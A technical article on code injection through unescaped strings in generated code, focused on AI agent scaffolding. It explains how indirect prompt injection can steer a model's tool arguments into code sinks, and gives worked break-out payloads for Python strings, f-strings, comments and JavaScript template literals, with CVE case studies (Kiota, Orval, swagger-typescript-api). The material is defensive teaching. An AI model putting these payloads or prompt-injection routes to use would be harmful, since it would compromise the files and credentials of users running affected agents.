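# Code injection through unescaped strings in generated code, and how it affects AI agent software

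## How agent software turns text into source code

Code injection is a security flaw in which text that a program should treat as data runs as part of the program. The flaw is older than language models. Early web applications put text from visitors straight into database queries, so a visitor who knew the query language could add commands. Writing about flaws in frameworks for building AI agents, Microsoft compares today's agents to those applications because both connect untrusted input to operations that can do damage.

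The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. The software behind an agent often has to write source code, such as a Python settings file or a filter expression for a search. The quick way to do this is to insert text into a code template, but this fails when the text contains a character that has a special meaning in the programming language.

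### The program around the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. Everything else an agent does comes from the agent scaffolding, an ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and handles the results. Some sources define the word more narrowly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the layer that shapes what the model sees, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the layer that calls the model and executes its tool calls, though it notes that both words also have broader uses. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the whole software wrapper. This broader sense is more useful for discussing code injection, because a string can enter through one layer and become code in another.

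*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of this wrapper in agents that people install on their own machines: a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a skill loader (skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads on demand), a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. Each part runs with the agent's full privileges, so a mistake in routine string handling can expose the user's files, shell and stored passwords.

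A model acts only through tool calls, which the scaffolding carries out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer first supplies a schema that defines the form of each tool's inputs. When the model selects a tool, it emits the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. The scaffolding extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then emit another call. In Microsoft's example, a user types "Find hotels in Paris" and the model calls a search tool with the named argument `city="Paris"`. The developer chose the name, `city`, and the model chose the value, so `Paris` is a model-controlled string.

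If the schema requires only that `city` be a string, both `Paris` and a page of Python are valid values. A developer can restrict the field to a fixed list of cities, but can't write such a list for free text such as a name, a search phrase or a description.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly. In the indirect form, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* explains, the instructions are in material the model reads as it works, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. A page of hotel reviews could contain an instruction to search for a particular "city", spelled exactly as the attacker wants. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's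 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this is its third year at the top despite relatively few recorded incidents, which suggests that the rank reflects exposure more than the number of attacks. Improper output handling, which means using a model's output without checking it, ranks last of the ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Code injection through a tool argument usually needs both weaknesses, because the attacker has to steer the model and the scaffolding has to mishandle the resulting string.

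For this reason, Microsoft says developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. The rule makes sense even for an agent whose only user is its owner, because the owner seldom writes the web pages that the agent reads. Some text also reaches the scaffolding without passing through a model, such as the description that a third party publishes with its web service, or an agent's saved settings. Untrusted text here means any text that an attacker could have written, whether or not it passes through a model.

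### Strings inside source code

Source code is text, so a programming language needs rules to distinguish characters that are instructions from those that are data. A literal is a piece of source code that stands for a fixed value. For example, `7` is a numeric literal and `"Paris"` is a string literal. The quotation marks around `Paris` show where the value starts and ends, but are not part of it.

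A delimiter is the character or sequence that ends a region of source code. For string literals the rule in the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* is short: the quote that starts the literal also terminates it. A literal that opens with a double quote can therefore contain single quotes freely, and the next plain double quote closes it. Python also has triple-quoted strings, which open with three quotes in a row and may run over several lines; only three unescaped quotes of the same kind close them. A comment, which Python ignores, starts at a hash sign and stops at the end of the line, so its delimiter is the line break. (The Python documentation itself uses "delimiter" for a different set of symbols, among them brackets, commas and colons.)

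Sometimes a string has to contain the same quotation mark that encloses it. In Python, a backslash before a character changes that character's meaning, which is called escaping. In `"The \"Grand\" Hotel"`, the two inner quotes are part of the value, but the backslashes are not. To include a backslash in an ordinary string, a programmer therefore has to write two. The sequence `\n` stands for a line break, which a string in single or double quotes cannot contain directly.

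A code template is source code with gaps that a program fills with text. The short generator below uses a template with one gap to write a Python file that contains an agent's description.

```python
def write_agent_file(description):
    source = f'DESCRIPTION = "{description}"\n'
    with open("agent_config.py", "w", encoding="utf-8") as file:
        file.write(source)

write_agent_file("Finds hotels and compares their prices.")
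```

The second line does the work. The letter `f` before the opening quote marks a formatted string, in which Python replaces the expression in curly braces with its value. Here that value is the description, and Python inserts its characters exactly as they stand, with no escaping. To place text into a template in this way, or by joining strings with a plus sign, is to splice it. The last two lines of the function save the result, so after the call `agent_config.py` contains one line:

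```python
DESCRIPTION = "Finds hotels and compares their prices."
```

This is correct Python, and a program that loads the file gets the right description.

The generator contains two layers of quotation marks, which are easy to confuse. The single quotes delimit the template string in the generator's own source. The double quotes inside the template are ordinary characters at that stage, and become delimiters only when Python parses `agent_config.py` as a program. A developer reading the second line sees a quoted placeholder, but Python does not check that the inner quotes match when it runs that line.

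When Python parses the new file, it reads a name, an equals sign, an opening quote, 39 characters of content and a closing quote. The file does not record that the developer wrote the quotes and someone else wrote the 39 characters. The output above is correct because this description happens to contain no double quote, backslash or line break. A double quote in a description can end the literal early, so that Python reads the rest as code (a break-out).

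### Code on request and data inside code

Agents also deliberately run a lot of code written by a model, which is a separate case from the generator above. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application for complex calculations. A user submits a problem, a language model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code and returns the answer. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe a general-purpose scaffold, built on the smolagents framework, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. To search the internet, for example, it writes a program that performs the search.

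Requested code has its own dangers. *Generative AI Models* describes a scenario in which an attacker who influences the calculator's model could get it to write code that encrypts a connected database or sends the contents to the attacker. Escaping quotation marks would not prevent this, because the harmful program, like the useful one, is valid Python and arrives where the software expects a program. Protection has to come from other measures, mainly limits on what the running code can access.

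The agent's description is different because nobody asked the person who supplied it for a program. The developer wrote the one-line program and left a gap for a value, and whatever fills that gap should stay a value even when it looks like code. If someone describes their agent as `print("hello")`, a correct generator produces a file whose description is a 14-character string, and loading that file prints nothing. A rough way to tell whether text is meant as a value or as code is to imagine replacing it with a plain English sentence. A description or a city name can be replaced without causing an error, though the search may find no hotels. The calculator stops with a syntax error because it needs code.

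*VIPER-MCP* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It looks for vulnerabilities in servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It does not count a tool as vulnerable if the tool is meant to run arbitrary commands, on the grounds that calling such a tool is expected behaviour and exploits no unintended flow of data. Code injection through unescaped strings does involve an unintended flow, because a value from a model or a third party is spliced into code the developer wrote and should have stayed data there.

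The distinction matters in practice because one agent can contain both. Anthropic, for example, offers a code-execution tool that runs the model's programs on Anthropic's servers, while tools that a developer defines run inside the developer's own application. Suppose such an application also has a hotel search that splices `city` into a Python expression. The remote environment isolates the programs that the model writes on request, but not the expression, which runs in the application's own process with all of the application's access. The agent's ability to run code remotely is therefore a poor reason to leave the splice unfixed.

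### From text to running code

A spliced string does no harm until some operation turns it into running code. That operation is called the sink, a term from the study of taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted input flows from a source into a sensitive operation. Many authors use the term more broadly. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), for example, counts any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect, such as one that sends email. The narrower sense is enough for code injection. Most of these sinks are older than agents, but *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) observes that language models may become a new source of untrusted input for them.

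Some sinks evaluate text immediately. Python's `eval` takes a single expression as a string and returns its value, so `eval("2 + 3")` gives 5. Python's `exec` takes whole statements, so `exec('print("hello")')` prints a greeting. JavaScript also has `eval`, as well as the `Function` constructor, which builds a function from text. For example, `new Function("x", "return x + 1")` produces a function that adds one to its input, and the body text runs whenever the program calls it. In Node.js, the usual environment for JavaScript outside the browser, `exec` instead starts a shell command. *VIPER-MCP* is referring to shell commands when it lists `exec` and `spawn` as dangerous destinations for tool arguments. Shell commands pose a related problem with different delimiters.

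The other form of sink is a file that one program writes and another later imports, as with the generator above. The generator calls neither `eval` nor `exec` and only writes the description to disk as text. Python parses the description when another program, maybe on another machine a week later, executes `import agent_config`, and importing a Python file runs the statements in it. A developer who searches the generator's source for `eval` will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the description is never executed. Zhang and colleagues put both forms in one category of their taxonomy, which includes `eval`, the skill loader and dynamic `require`, a JavaScript call that loads a file chosen while the program runs. Their guard for this category is to check, before execution, whether the operand is safe to pass on.

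The argument layer comes earlier. There, the scaffolding checks each untrusted value, or encodes it (rewrites it so that it stays a single value), before placing it in code. In the generator, this layer would sit just above the line that builds `source`. In a tool call, it comes after the scaffolding extracts the arguments and before it builds an expression from them. This is the last point at which the program still holds the value and the template separately. Once they are joined into one string, a guard at the sink has to infer from the characters alone what the developer meant.

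Neither JSON encoding nor the language model makes a tool argument safe to insert into Python source code. JSON, like Python, escapes double quotes with a backslash, but the scaffolding removes that backslash when it decodes the JSON, so the string that reaches the Python template contains a bare quote. *Ghost in the Agent* treats text as tainted if the content of tainted text causally contributed to it, even when a language model processed the text in between. By that definition, a summary of a hostile web page is as untrusted as the page, and a value that the model appears to have composed itself needs the same treatment at the argument layer as one that it copied.

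## How a spliced string leaves its literal in Python

Python reads source code from left to right and uses a few fixed rules to split it into tokens such as names, numbers, strings and operators. The Python documentation calls this stage lexical analysis. It determines where each string starts and stops before a parser works out how the tokens fit together. A spliced string that breaks out of its literal exploits the rules that determine where the string ends.

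### What ends a string or a comment

| Place in the source | What ends it | What a backslash does | A line break inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| String in single or double quotes | The next unescaped quote of the same kind | Starts an escape sequence: `\"` is a quote, `\\` is a backslash | An error, unless a backslash comes directly before it |
| Triple-quoted string | Three unescaped quotes in a row, of the kind that opened it | The same | Allowed, and part of the value |
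| Raw string, such as `r"..."` | The same quotes as without the `r` | Stays in the value, but still keeps the next quote from ending the string | The same as without the `r`, except that a backslash before it stays in the value |
| Comment | The end of the line | Nothing | Ends the comment |

Python reads a backslash and the character after it as a pair, so whether a quote can end the string depends on the number of backslashes directly before it. If the number is even, including zero, the backslashes pair with each other and the quote can end the string. If it is odd, the last backslash pairs with the quote and the string continues.

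Putting somebody else's text in a raw string is unsafe. Backslashes in a raw string are ordinary characters, but Python still applies the pairing rule when it looks for the closing quote. `r"\""` is a string of two characters, a backslash and a double quote, while `r"\"` is an error because the string never ends. No raw string can end in an odd number of backslashes, so no encoder can write every possible value as a raw string.

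This choice arises in LLVM's *Add docstring for generated python op classes*, which proposes adding docstrings, the triple-quoted strings that document a class or function, to Python classes generated by a compiler project. Its author tried a description containing the path `c:\users\me\stuff`. An ordinary docstring failed with an error about an incomplete `\u` escape, because Python read the start of `\users` as one. A raw docstring kept the path intact, and `\"\"\"` did not end it, but those backslashes appeared in the printed documentation. The author settled on raw docstrings. In the example, the closing quotes are on their own line, so a description ending in a backslash would be followed by a line break. If the closing quotes were on the same line, the backslash would escape the first one.

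Comments have no escape character. A backslash at the end of a comment does not continue it onto the next line, and the two typed characters `\n` are harmless there because Python decodes escape sequences only in strings. An actual line break ends the comment. Python recognises three kinds on every platform, even mixed in one file: a line feed (LF, written `\n` in a string), a carriage return followed by a line feed (CR LF, `\r\n`), and a carriage return alone (CR, `\r`), which old Macintosh files used. It also converts each of them to a line feed inside string literals, so text with a bare carriage return silently changes when it is placed in a triple-quoted string.

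Python also reads the content of some comments. If a comment on the first or second line contains something like `coding: latin-1`, Python decodes the whole file with that encoding. If a generator puts an untrusted title in a comment at the top of its output, whoever wrote the title can choose the encoding. Keeping untrusted text out of the first two lines prevents this.

F-strings, or formatted strings, allow injection without any break-out, because Python evaluates whatever expression stands in their braces. A doubled brace stands for an ordinary one. This evaluation is no danger in the f-string that a generator uses as its template, because Python does not search the inserted value for more braces. It becomes one when the generated file contains an f-string of its own:

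```python
description = "{print(42)}"
source = f'def greet(user):\n    return f"Hello {{user}}. {description}"\n'
```

The generated file then defines this function:

```python
def greet(user):
    return f"Hello {user}. {print(42)}"
```

Every call to `greet` prints 42. The hostile value contains no quote, backslash or line break, so escaping those characters would have changed nothing. An encoder for f-strings must also double the braces. It should not rely on Python's older restrictions on f-string expressions, because since Python 3.12 these expressions may contain backslashes, comments and the same quotation mark that encloses the string. PHP similarly gives the dollar sign special meaning in double-quoted strings, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-59859* (2026) describes how Kiota, a code generator from Microsoft, left that character unescaped in generated PHP code.

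### A break-out in three steps

The generator that writes an agent's description into a settings file builds its output with one line:

```python
source = f'DESCRIPTION = "{description}"\n'
```

Suppose that the description it receives is this:

```text
Finds hotels."; print("hello") #
```

The resulting file contains:

```python
DESCRIPTION = "Finds hotels."; print("hello") #"
```

Importing the file prints `hello`. For this to happen, the spliced value has to close the string literal, add a statement, and make the remaining text valid Python.

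The double quote after `hotels.` matches the opening quote and has no backslash before it, so it ends the region.

Python allows several statements on one line if semicolons separate them, so the semicolon ends the assignment and the supplied code that follows it, `print("hello")`, is a separate statement.

The attacker can't remove the template's closing quote, because the generator adds it after the value. That quote would otherwise open a new string that never ends, so the attacker ends the value with a hash sign, which turns the quote into a comment.

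The syntax tree shows the change. Python's `ast` module produces such trees, and the outlines below leave out some of its bookkeeping. For the harmless description used earlier, the tree has one statement, whose value is a constant:

```text
Module
└── Assign
    ├── target: Name DESCRIPTION
    └── value:  Constant "Finds hotels and compares their prices."
```

With the hostile description, the same template produces two statements:

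```text
Module
├── Assign
│   ├── target: Name DESCRIPTION
│   └── value:  Constant "Finds hotels."
└── Expr
    └── Call
        ├── function: Name print
        └── argument: Constant "hello"
```

The second tree contains a function call that appears nowhere in the developer's template.

The text after the injection has to parse, because Python parses a whole file before it runs any of it. Without the hash sign, the stray quote causes a syntax error and nothing prints, not even the injected statement that comes before the error. Innocent text often causes this kind of failure. quicktype's *python* (2019), a bug report on a tool that generates code from JSON schemas, gives the description `type is "output"`, which the tool placed between triple quotes. The last quote of the description and the three that follow make four in a row. Python ends the string at the third, which leaves one over.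 Escaping runs of three quotes would not have helped, since the description contains no such run. Even with no attacker involved, a report like this is a security warning, because it means that text from outside can change where a string ends.

A filter that removes hash signs does not prevent the break-out. The value could end in `; "` instead, so that the template's closing quote completes an empty string, which Python accepts as a statement that does nothing. Removing semicolons as well leaves this possibility:

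```text
Finds hotels." + str(print("hello")) + "
```

The file it produces is valid, and it prints `hello` too:

```python
DESCRIPTION = "Finds hotels." + str(print("hello")) + ""
```

Here the injected code is part of an expression, and the file still has only one statement, so a check that counts statements would miss it. In the syntax tree, the assigned value has changed from a constant to an addition that contains a function call. Every variant on this template must include a double quote, because no other character can end the literal.

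### Why escaping the quotes is not enough

The obvious repair is to put a backslash before every double quote in the value:

```python
safe = description.replace('"', '\\"')
source = f'DESCRIPTION = "{safe}"\n'
```

The second argument of `replace` looks like three characters but stands for two, a backslash and a quote. This does stop the values above, whose quotes all become `\"` and stay inside the string. It fails when the value brings a backslash of its own:

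```text
Finds hotels.\"; print('hello') #
```

The repair adds a backslash before the double quote, which now has two in front of it:

```python
DESCRIPTION = "Finds hotels.\\"; print('hello') #"
```

By the pairing rule, the attacker's backslash escapes the one the developer's repair added, so the quote after them ends the string. The injected statement uses single quotes because the repair would have put a backslash before each double quote, which is a syntax error outside a string.

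A correct encoder for this context doubles every backslash and then escapes every quote. If it escapes the quotes first, it then doubles the backslashes it has just added, and every ordinary quote in the value becomes a delimiter again. The encoder should also write line breaks as `\n` and `\r`. A raw line break in an ordinary string causes a syntax error that stops the settings file from loading, though it doesn't let the value break out of the string.

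In a triple-quoted string, a backslash can break the literal even when the value has no quote next to it. The following generator writes two fields one after the other. Its cleaning function puts a backslash before each quote in a run of three but leaves existing backslashes unchanged.

```python
def clean(text):
    return text.replace('"""', '\\"\\"\\"')

source = f'TITLE = """{clean(title)}"""\nDETAILS = """{clean(details)}"""\n'
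```

Suppose the same third party supplies both values:

```text
title:    Hotel finder\
details:  ; print("hello") #
```

Neither contains three quotes in a row, so `clean` returns both unchanged, and the generator writes:

```python
TITLE = """Hotel finder\"""
DETAILS = """; print("hello") #"""
```

Python assigns `TITLE` but never `DETAILS` here, although the code appears to assign both. Python opens a triple-quoted string on the first line and reaches `\"`, an escaped quote. Only two quotes remain on that line, too few to end the string, so it continues across the line break and the text `DETAILS = ` becomes part of the value of `TITLE`. The three quotes meant to open the second field then end the string. Python reads the second field as code, prints `hello` when a program loads the file, and treats the final three quotes as a comment.

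The title ends in a backslash but contains no quotation mark, and the details contain no backslash and no triple quote. A filter that checks each value separately for three quotes, or for a backslash beside a quote, therefore finds neither. If the details are an ordinary sentence, the title only causes a Python syntax error. To inject code, an attacker must control both fields, which is likely where the same author supplies a name and a description. Doubling the backslashes before escaping the quotes prevents the injection, because the title then ends in an escaped backslash and the first closing delimiter works again.

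### Kiota: docstring rules applied to a comment

Kiota's Python generator had a flaw that caused it to escape text for one part of the source code but write it into another. Kiota reads an OpenAPI description, a standard file that lists a web service's operations and data types, and generates classes for calling the service. The file can restrict a field to a fixed set of values, known as an enum, and an extension named `x-ms-enum` lets the author describe each value. Kiota copied those descriptions into comments in the generated Python files.

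Miggo's *CVE-2026-59862* reproduces the text of GitHub advisory GHSA-7f3j-j7jj-r3vr and traces the flaw to two gaps. The code that handled enum values never called Kiota's general clean-up routine for descriptions, so control characters such as line breaks passed through. The Python generator then applied its own cleaner, which escaped backslashes and triple quotes but did not remove line feeds or carriage returns. Some of Kiota's generators for other languages did remove them. A line break in a description ended the comment, and the text after it was written to the file as code.

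An older version of the cleaner suggests how this came about. In November 2024, Tim's *Merge branch 'main' into 5635-php---doc-comments-with--lead-to-invalid-code* (2024) brought in a change that put a backslash before each quote in a run of three, on a line of code that already replaced every backslash with a forward slash. The project's changelog presents this as a fix for Python output that went wrong when descriptions contained the marks that open or close a comment. The new test passes in a description with three double quotes and looks for the backslashes. Neither the changelog nor the test mentions an attacker. Handling these characters makes sense for a docstring, where triple quotes and backslashes are dangerous and line breaks are welcome. In a comment, however, quotes and backslashes have no effect, and a line break ends the comment.

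A break-out from a comment also takes less work, because the template has no closing quote for the attacker to deal with. The remaining text is usually just the end of the line. What the attacker may have to match is the indentation, since Python uses leading spaces to decide which block a line belongs to. In this simplified file, which is not Kiota's actual output, the description consists of `Fewer than ten rooms`, a line break, four spaces and a call to `print`:

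```python
from enum import Enum

class HotelSize(str, Enum):
    # Fewer than ten rooms
    print("hello")
    SMALL = "small"
```

The four spaces put the statement inside the class, so Python runs it while creating the class. Without them, the file would be invalid because the class would have no body before the unindented line. In Kiota's case, according to the advisory, the injected line was at module scope, outside any class or function.

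OSV's *CVE-2026-59862* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, based on a rating that assumes no user action and counts only loss of availability. That rating is hard to reconcile with the advisory, which describes an attack that requires someone to generate a client from a malicious file and import it, and that can lead to theft of credentials and source code. Miggo lists Kiota 1.29.1 and 1.32.0 as fixed releases, whereas GitLab's *CVE-2026-59862* (2026) counts every version before 1.32.0 as affected. Upgrading Kiota does not change files it has already written, so the advisory also tells developers to regenerate their Python clients.

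Kiota's maintainers had dealt with injection through strings a few months earlier. GCVE's *GHSA-2HX3-VP6R-MG3F* (2026), published in April, describes values that Kiota wrote into string literals "without context-appropriate escaping". Its example is in C# but follows the same three steps. A default value closes the string, adds a statement that raises an error, and ends in `//`, which comments out the rest of the line. Version 1.31.1 fixed that flaw, but OSV lists 1.31.1 as affected by the Python comment flaw. The comments in Kiota's C# output needed another fix, in version 1.32.3. NVD's *CVE-2026-59860* explains that Kiota had failed to strip Unicode line terminators as well as ordinary newlines. Python's three line endings are therefore not a complete list for other languages.

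### A carriage return in datamodel-code-generator

datamodel-code-generator, a tool that writes Python data models from schemas, did take account of line breaks in comments, but only of one kind. One of its inputs is GraphQL, a language for describing and querying web services. A GraphQL schema can define a union, a type whose values may belong to any of several other types, and can attach a description to it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3561* (2026) explains that three of the tool's templates wrote this description as a Python comment, after a filter had added a hash sign at the start of each new line. In plain Python, the filter amounts to this:

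```python
comment = "# " + description.replace("\n", "\n# ") + "\n"
```

If a description consists of `Hotels or hostels`, a line feed and `print(42)`, the result is two lines of comment:

```python
# Hotels or hostels
# print(42)
```

With a bare carriage return in place of the line feed, `replace` finds nothing to change. Python still counts the carriage return as the end of a line, so it reads the file like this:

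```python
# Hotels or hostels
print(42)
```

The filter recognized the same line breaks as Python except for the bare carriage return, which also ends a line in Python. This character is hard to spot because some editors don't display it as a line break, so a reviewer may see one long comment.

A check for carriage returns has to run after all decoding, on the value that the template will receive. Searching the schema file would not have been reliable, because GraphQL's ordinary strings allow the escape `\r`. The file can contain a backslash and the letter r, which become a carriage return only when the library graphql-core decodes the string. GraphQL's block strings, which can span several lines, did not cause the same problem because the library standardises their line endings.

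The flaw affected versions from 0.25.0 up to, but not including, 0.60.1. Running the tool with ordinary settings on a hostile schema and importing the result was enough to trigger it. OSV's record scores it 7.8 out of 10, on the basis that a user must act and that the flaw can harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. That rating fits the mechanism better than Kiota's rating does. The fix is a function named `comment_safe`. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-54621*, it is in the code that builds each union and converts CR LF and bare CR to LF before the description reaches a template, so the existing filter adds its hash signs in the right places.

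GitLab's *CVE-2026-54654* (2026) reports that six of the tool's built-in templates also wrote another field into comments without handling line endings at all. That text came from a file of extra template data that the developer passes to the tool, so an attacker would first need to influence that file.

### One encoder for each context

The two products' mistakes are nearly opposite, and a small comparison shows why neither filter could do the other's job:

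| Spliced value | Between triple quotes | After a hash sign |
|---|---|---|
| `Hotels"""; print("hello") #` | Prints `hello` | Harmless |
| `Hotels`, then a line break, then `print("hello")` | Harmless | Prints `hello` |

A string is therefore safe only for a particular context, such as between triple quotes, in an ordinary string, or in a comment. A function name like `clean` or `sanitize` makes it unclear which context the programmer had in mind. `comment_safe` is a better name, but the function only makes the line endings uniform and relies on a filter in the template to put a hash sign after each one. A new template without that filter would bring the flaw back.

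A generator that writes one description into both a docstring and a comment needs a separate encoder for each. Both encoders should start from the original value, because running one after the other would leave stray backslashes in the comment. The right encoder also depends on whether the template already has quotes around the value. Python's built-in `repr` function writes a value as a complete literal with its own quotes, so it does not protect a value inserted between quotation marks already in the template.

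## Template literals and comments in generated JavaScript, TypeScript and Go

JavaScript strings in single or double quotes follow nearly the same rules as Python strings, so the break-outs shown for Python work there with small changes. JavaScript also has template literals, which are strings between backticks. MDN's *Template literals (Template strings)* explains that they can contain line breaks and placeholders of the form `${expression}`, which JavaScript replaces with the expression's value. They often appear in generated code because they are convenient for text with a variable part, such as a web address that contains a hotel's number.

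### Two ways out of a backtick string

This line of JavaScript generates another line of JavaScript, with an agent's description between backticks:

```javascript
const source = 'export const description = `' + value + '`;\n';
```

A description can break out by closing the literal, as in Python:

```text
Finds hotels.`; console.log(42); //
```

The generated file then contains a second statement. `console.log` is JavaScript's equivalent of `print`. The two slashes start a comment, so the parser ignores the leftover backtick.

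```javascript
export const description = `Finds hotels.`; console.log(42); //`;
```

A description can also leave the literal open and put an expression inside it:

```javascript
export const description = `Finds hotels.${console.log(42)}`;
```

The supplied value here, `Finds hotels.${console.log(42)}`, contains no backtick, but JavaScript still evaluates the expression and prints 42. The resulting string is `Finds hotels.undefined` because `console.log` returns `undefined`. The grammar in *ECMAScript Language*, the JavaScript standard maintained by the TC39 committee, treats a dollar sign as an ordinary character unless an opening brace directly follows it. Python's f-strings have the same weakness, but there a brace alone is enough.

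Neither hostile value contains a single or double quote, so a function that escapes only those characters returns both unchanged. `JSON.stringify`, a built-in function that writes a value as JSON, doesn't escape anything in them either. It escapes double quotes, backslashes and line breaks, which is right for a double-quoted JavaScript string, but it doesn't escape backticks or dollar signs. Escaping quotes also doesn't limit what the injected code can do, because that code can write its strings in backticks.

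An encoder for this context has to double every backslash, then put a backslash before every backtick and every dollar sign. As in Python, skipping the first step undoes the second: a value containing `\${` becomes `\\${`, and the expression is live again. It might seem enough to escape a dollar sign only where a brace follows. That fails when the generator places two values side by side:

```javascript
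const source = 'export const price = `' + currency + amount + '`;\n';
```

If `currency` is `$` and `amount` is `{console.log(42)}`, neither value contains `${`, but the two form it when the generator puts them next to each other in a template literal. The generator can escape every dollar sign without changing the text, because JavaScript reads `\$` as a plain dollar sign.

The encoder is not suitable for template literals tagged with `String.raw`, a function that keeps backslashes as written. According to MDN, backticks and `${` are still special in these literals, and escaping them leaves extra backslashes in the result. Python's raw strings are poorly suited to untrusted text for much the same reason.

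### Four flaws in swagger-typescript-api

swagger-typescript-api reads an OpenAPI description of a web service and generates a client for it in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations. The client sends its requests either through `fetch`, a function built into browsers and Node.js, or through a library, axios. On 29 July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute published records of four code injection flaws in the tool: INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54661* (2026), *CVE-2026-54662* (2026), *CVE-2026-54664* (2026) and *CVE-2026-54666* (2026). Each has a severity score of 8.3 out of 10.

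| Flaw | Text from the API description | Context | Missing encoding | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-54664 | Enum values | Double-quoted string in an enum | Double quotes, backslashes, line breaks | 13.12.2 |
| CVE-2026-54662 | Server address, in the fetch client | Double-quoted string in a class | The same | 13.12.2 |
| CVE-2026-54661 | Server address, in the axios client | Double-quoted string in an object | The same | 13.12.2 |
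| CVE-2026-54666 | Path keys, such as `/hotels/{id}` | Template literal in a method | Backticks, `${`, backslashes | 13.12.2 |

The enum flaw came from `Ts.StringValue`, a helper function that turned a value into a string literal. Corgea's *swagger-typescript-api vulnerable to code injection via unescaped enum string values*, a copy of the project's advisory, shows that the function only put a double quote on each side of the value, without escaping anything inside it. The project's only escape function replaced `*/`, the sequence that ends a block comment, and the enum code never called it.

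After the attacker's text closes the string, it is still inside the enum, where JavaScript statements are not valid. The value in the advisory therefore also closes the enum with a brace and opens a new block. The template's closing brace for the enum then closes that block, and the file parses.

Mondoo's *GHSA-hqj5-cw9f-rx67* shows that the fetch client makes the server address the initial value of a class field called `baseUrl`. Injected text can't put a statement directly in the class body, but it can declare another field whose initial value is a function call. In the axios client, the address is part of an object that the constructor passes to axios. Corgea's advisory on that client points out that a statement can't go there either, but a property name can, and JavaScript evaluates an expression in square brackets to get the name.

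These three attacks need different text after the quote. A filter for suspicious semicolons or braces would need separate rules for enums, classes and objects, and would probably miss something. An encoder doesn't need those rules, because all three values must first close a double-quoted string. Corgea's advisories recommend escaping the double quote, the backslash, the usual control characters and two Unicode line separators, and they accept `JSON.stringify` as a one-line way to do it. `JSON.stringify` leaves the Unicode separators unescaped, but in current JavaScript that makes no difference inside a quoted string.

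According to Corgea's enum advisory, other parts of the tool also call `Ts.StringValue` but are safe by accident, because they place the result in type declarations, which disappear when TypeScript is compiled to JavaScript. These places may not be safe, since a value that can close the body of an enum could presumably close the body of an interface too. Escaping inside the helper, as the advisory recommends, protects every caller either way.

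According to NewReleases' *npm swagger-typescript-api 13.12.2*, the maintainers escaped the server address once, before either client's template receives it. This fixes both flaws at once. However, the stored address is now escaped only for double-quoted strings, so a future template that put it between backticks would be vulnerable again.

The path flaw is harder to fix because the generator needs `${` itself. An OpenAPI path marks its variable parts with braces, and the generator rewrites `/hotels/{id}` so that the client can fill in the number:

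```typescript
path: `/hotels/${id}`,
```

Corgea's *swagger-typescript-api vulnerable to code injection via unescaped OpenAPI path strings* explains that the rewriting step looks for a brace or a colon followed by a simple name and changes only those. A path that already contains a longer expression passes through untouched. The path `/hotels/${console.log(42)}` therefore produces this line:

```typescript
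path: `/hotels/${console.log(42)}`,
```

Both lines are valid TypeScript with the same structure. Biome, which formats the generated files, accepts the injected expression and spreads it over several lines. Successful formatting shows only that the file parses.

Escaping the finished path would disable the generator's own `${id}` along with the attacker's expression. The release instead escapes the path while preserving the placeholders for parameters that the API description declares. Corgea's advisory also proposes doing without the template literal. The generator could write the fixed parts of the path as ordinary strings and join them to the parameters with plus signs:

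```typescript
path: "/hotels/" + id,
```

This design seems more robust because it never puts the fixed text and the variable in the same literal. The fixed text then needs only the encoder for double-quoted strings, and nobody has to work out later which dollar signs were meant to start an interpolation.

### Orval: an escape function for the wrong context

Orval, another generator of TypeScript clients, ended up with a function that escaped quotes but not the end of a comment. This was nearly the reverse of the problem in swagger-typescript-api, which could escape the end of a comment but not a quote.

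JavaScript's block comments start with `/*` and stop at the first `*/`. They can't nest, and a quotation mark inside one has no effect. Orval copied text from `x-enumDescriptions`, an optional field that describes each value of an enum, into the code it generated. OSV's *GHSA-h526-wf6g-67jv* (2026), published in January, reports that it did so without proper escaping, shortly after the project had patched a similar flaw in its generator of MCP servers. The flaw also has the number CVE-2026-23947. A simplified template shows how it works (Orval's actual output is more elaborate). Suppose the description is this:

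```text
Fewer than ten rooms */ console.log(42); /*
```

The template puts it between comment markers:

```typescript
/* Fewer than ten rooms */ console.log(42); /* */
const SMALL = "small";
```

The first `*/` ends the comment, and the statement after it is ordinary code. The `/*` at the end of the value opens a second comment, which the template's own `*/` closes.

Orval released versions 7.19.0 and 8.0.2 to fix this. Nine days after the first advisory, OSV's *GHSA-gch2-phqh-fg9q* (2026) reported that the fix was incomplete. The escape function, `jsStringEscape`, is meant for strings. It escaped single quotes, double quotes and some other characters, but not the asterisk or the slash, so it would leave the example above unchanged. Versions 7.21.0 and 8.2.0 contain the second fix. OSV scores both flaws 9.3 out of 10.

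NVD's *CVE-2026-25141* describes the second flaw differently, attributing it to the characters `[]()!+`, which are enough to write any JavaScript program in a style known as JSFuck. The attacker in the advisory used this style because it needs no quotes. `jsStringEscape` puts a backslash before each quote, which is a syntax error outside a string, so it would have broken any injected code that contained quotes. But the brackets matter only after `*/` has ended the comment. A developer who filtered brackets after reading the NVD record would not stop an attacker from ending the comment.

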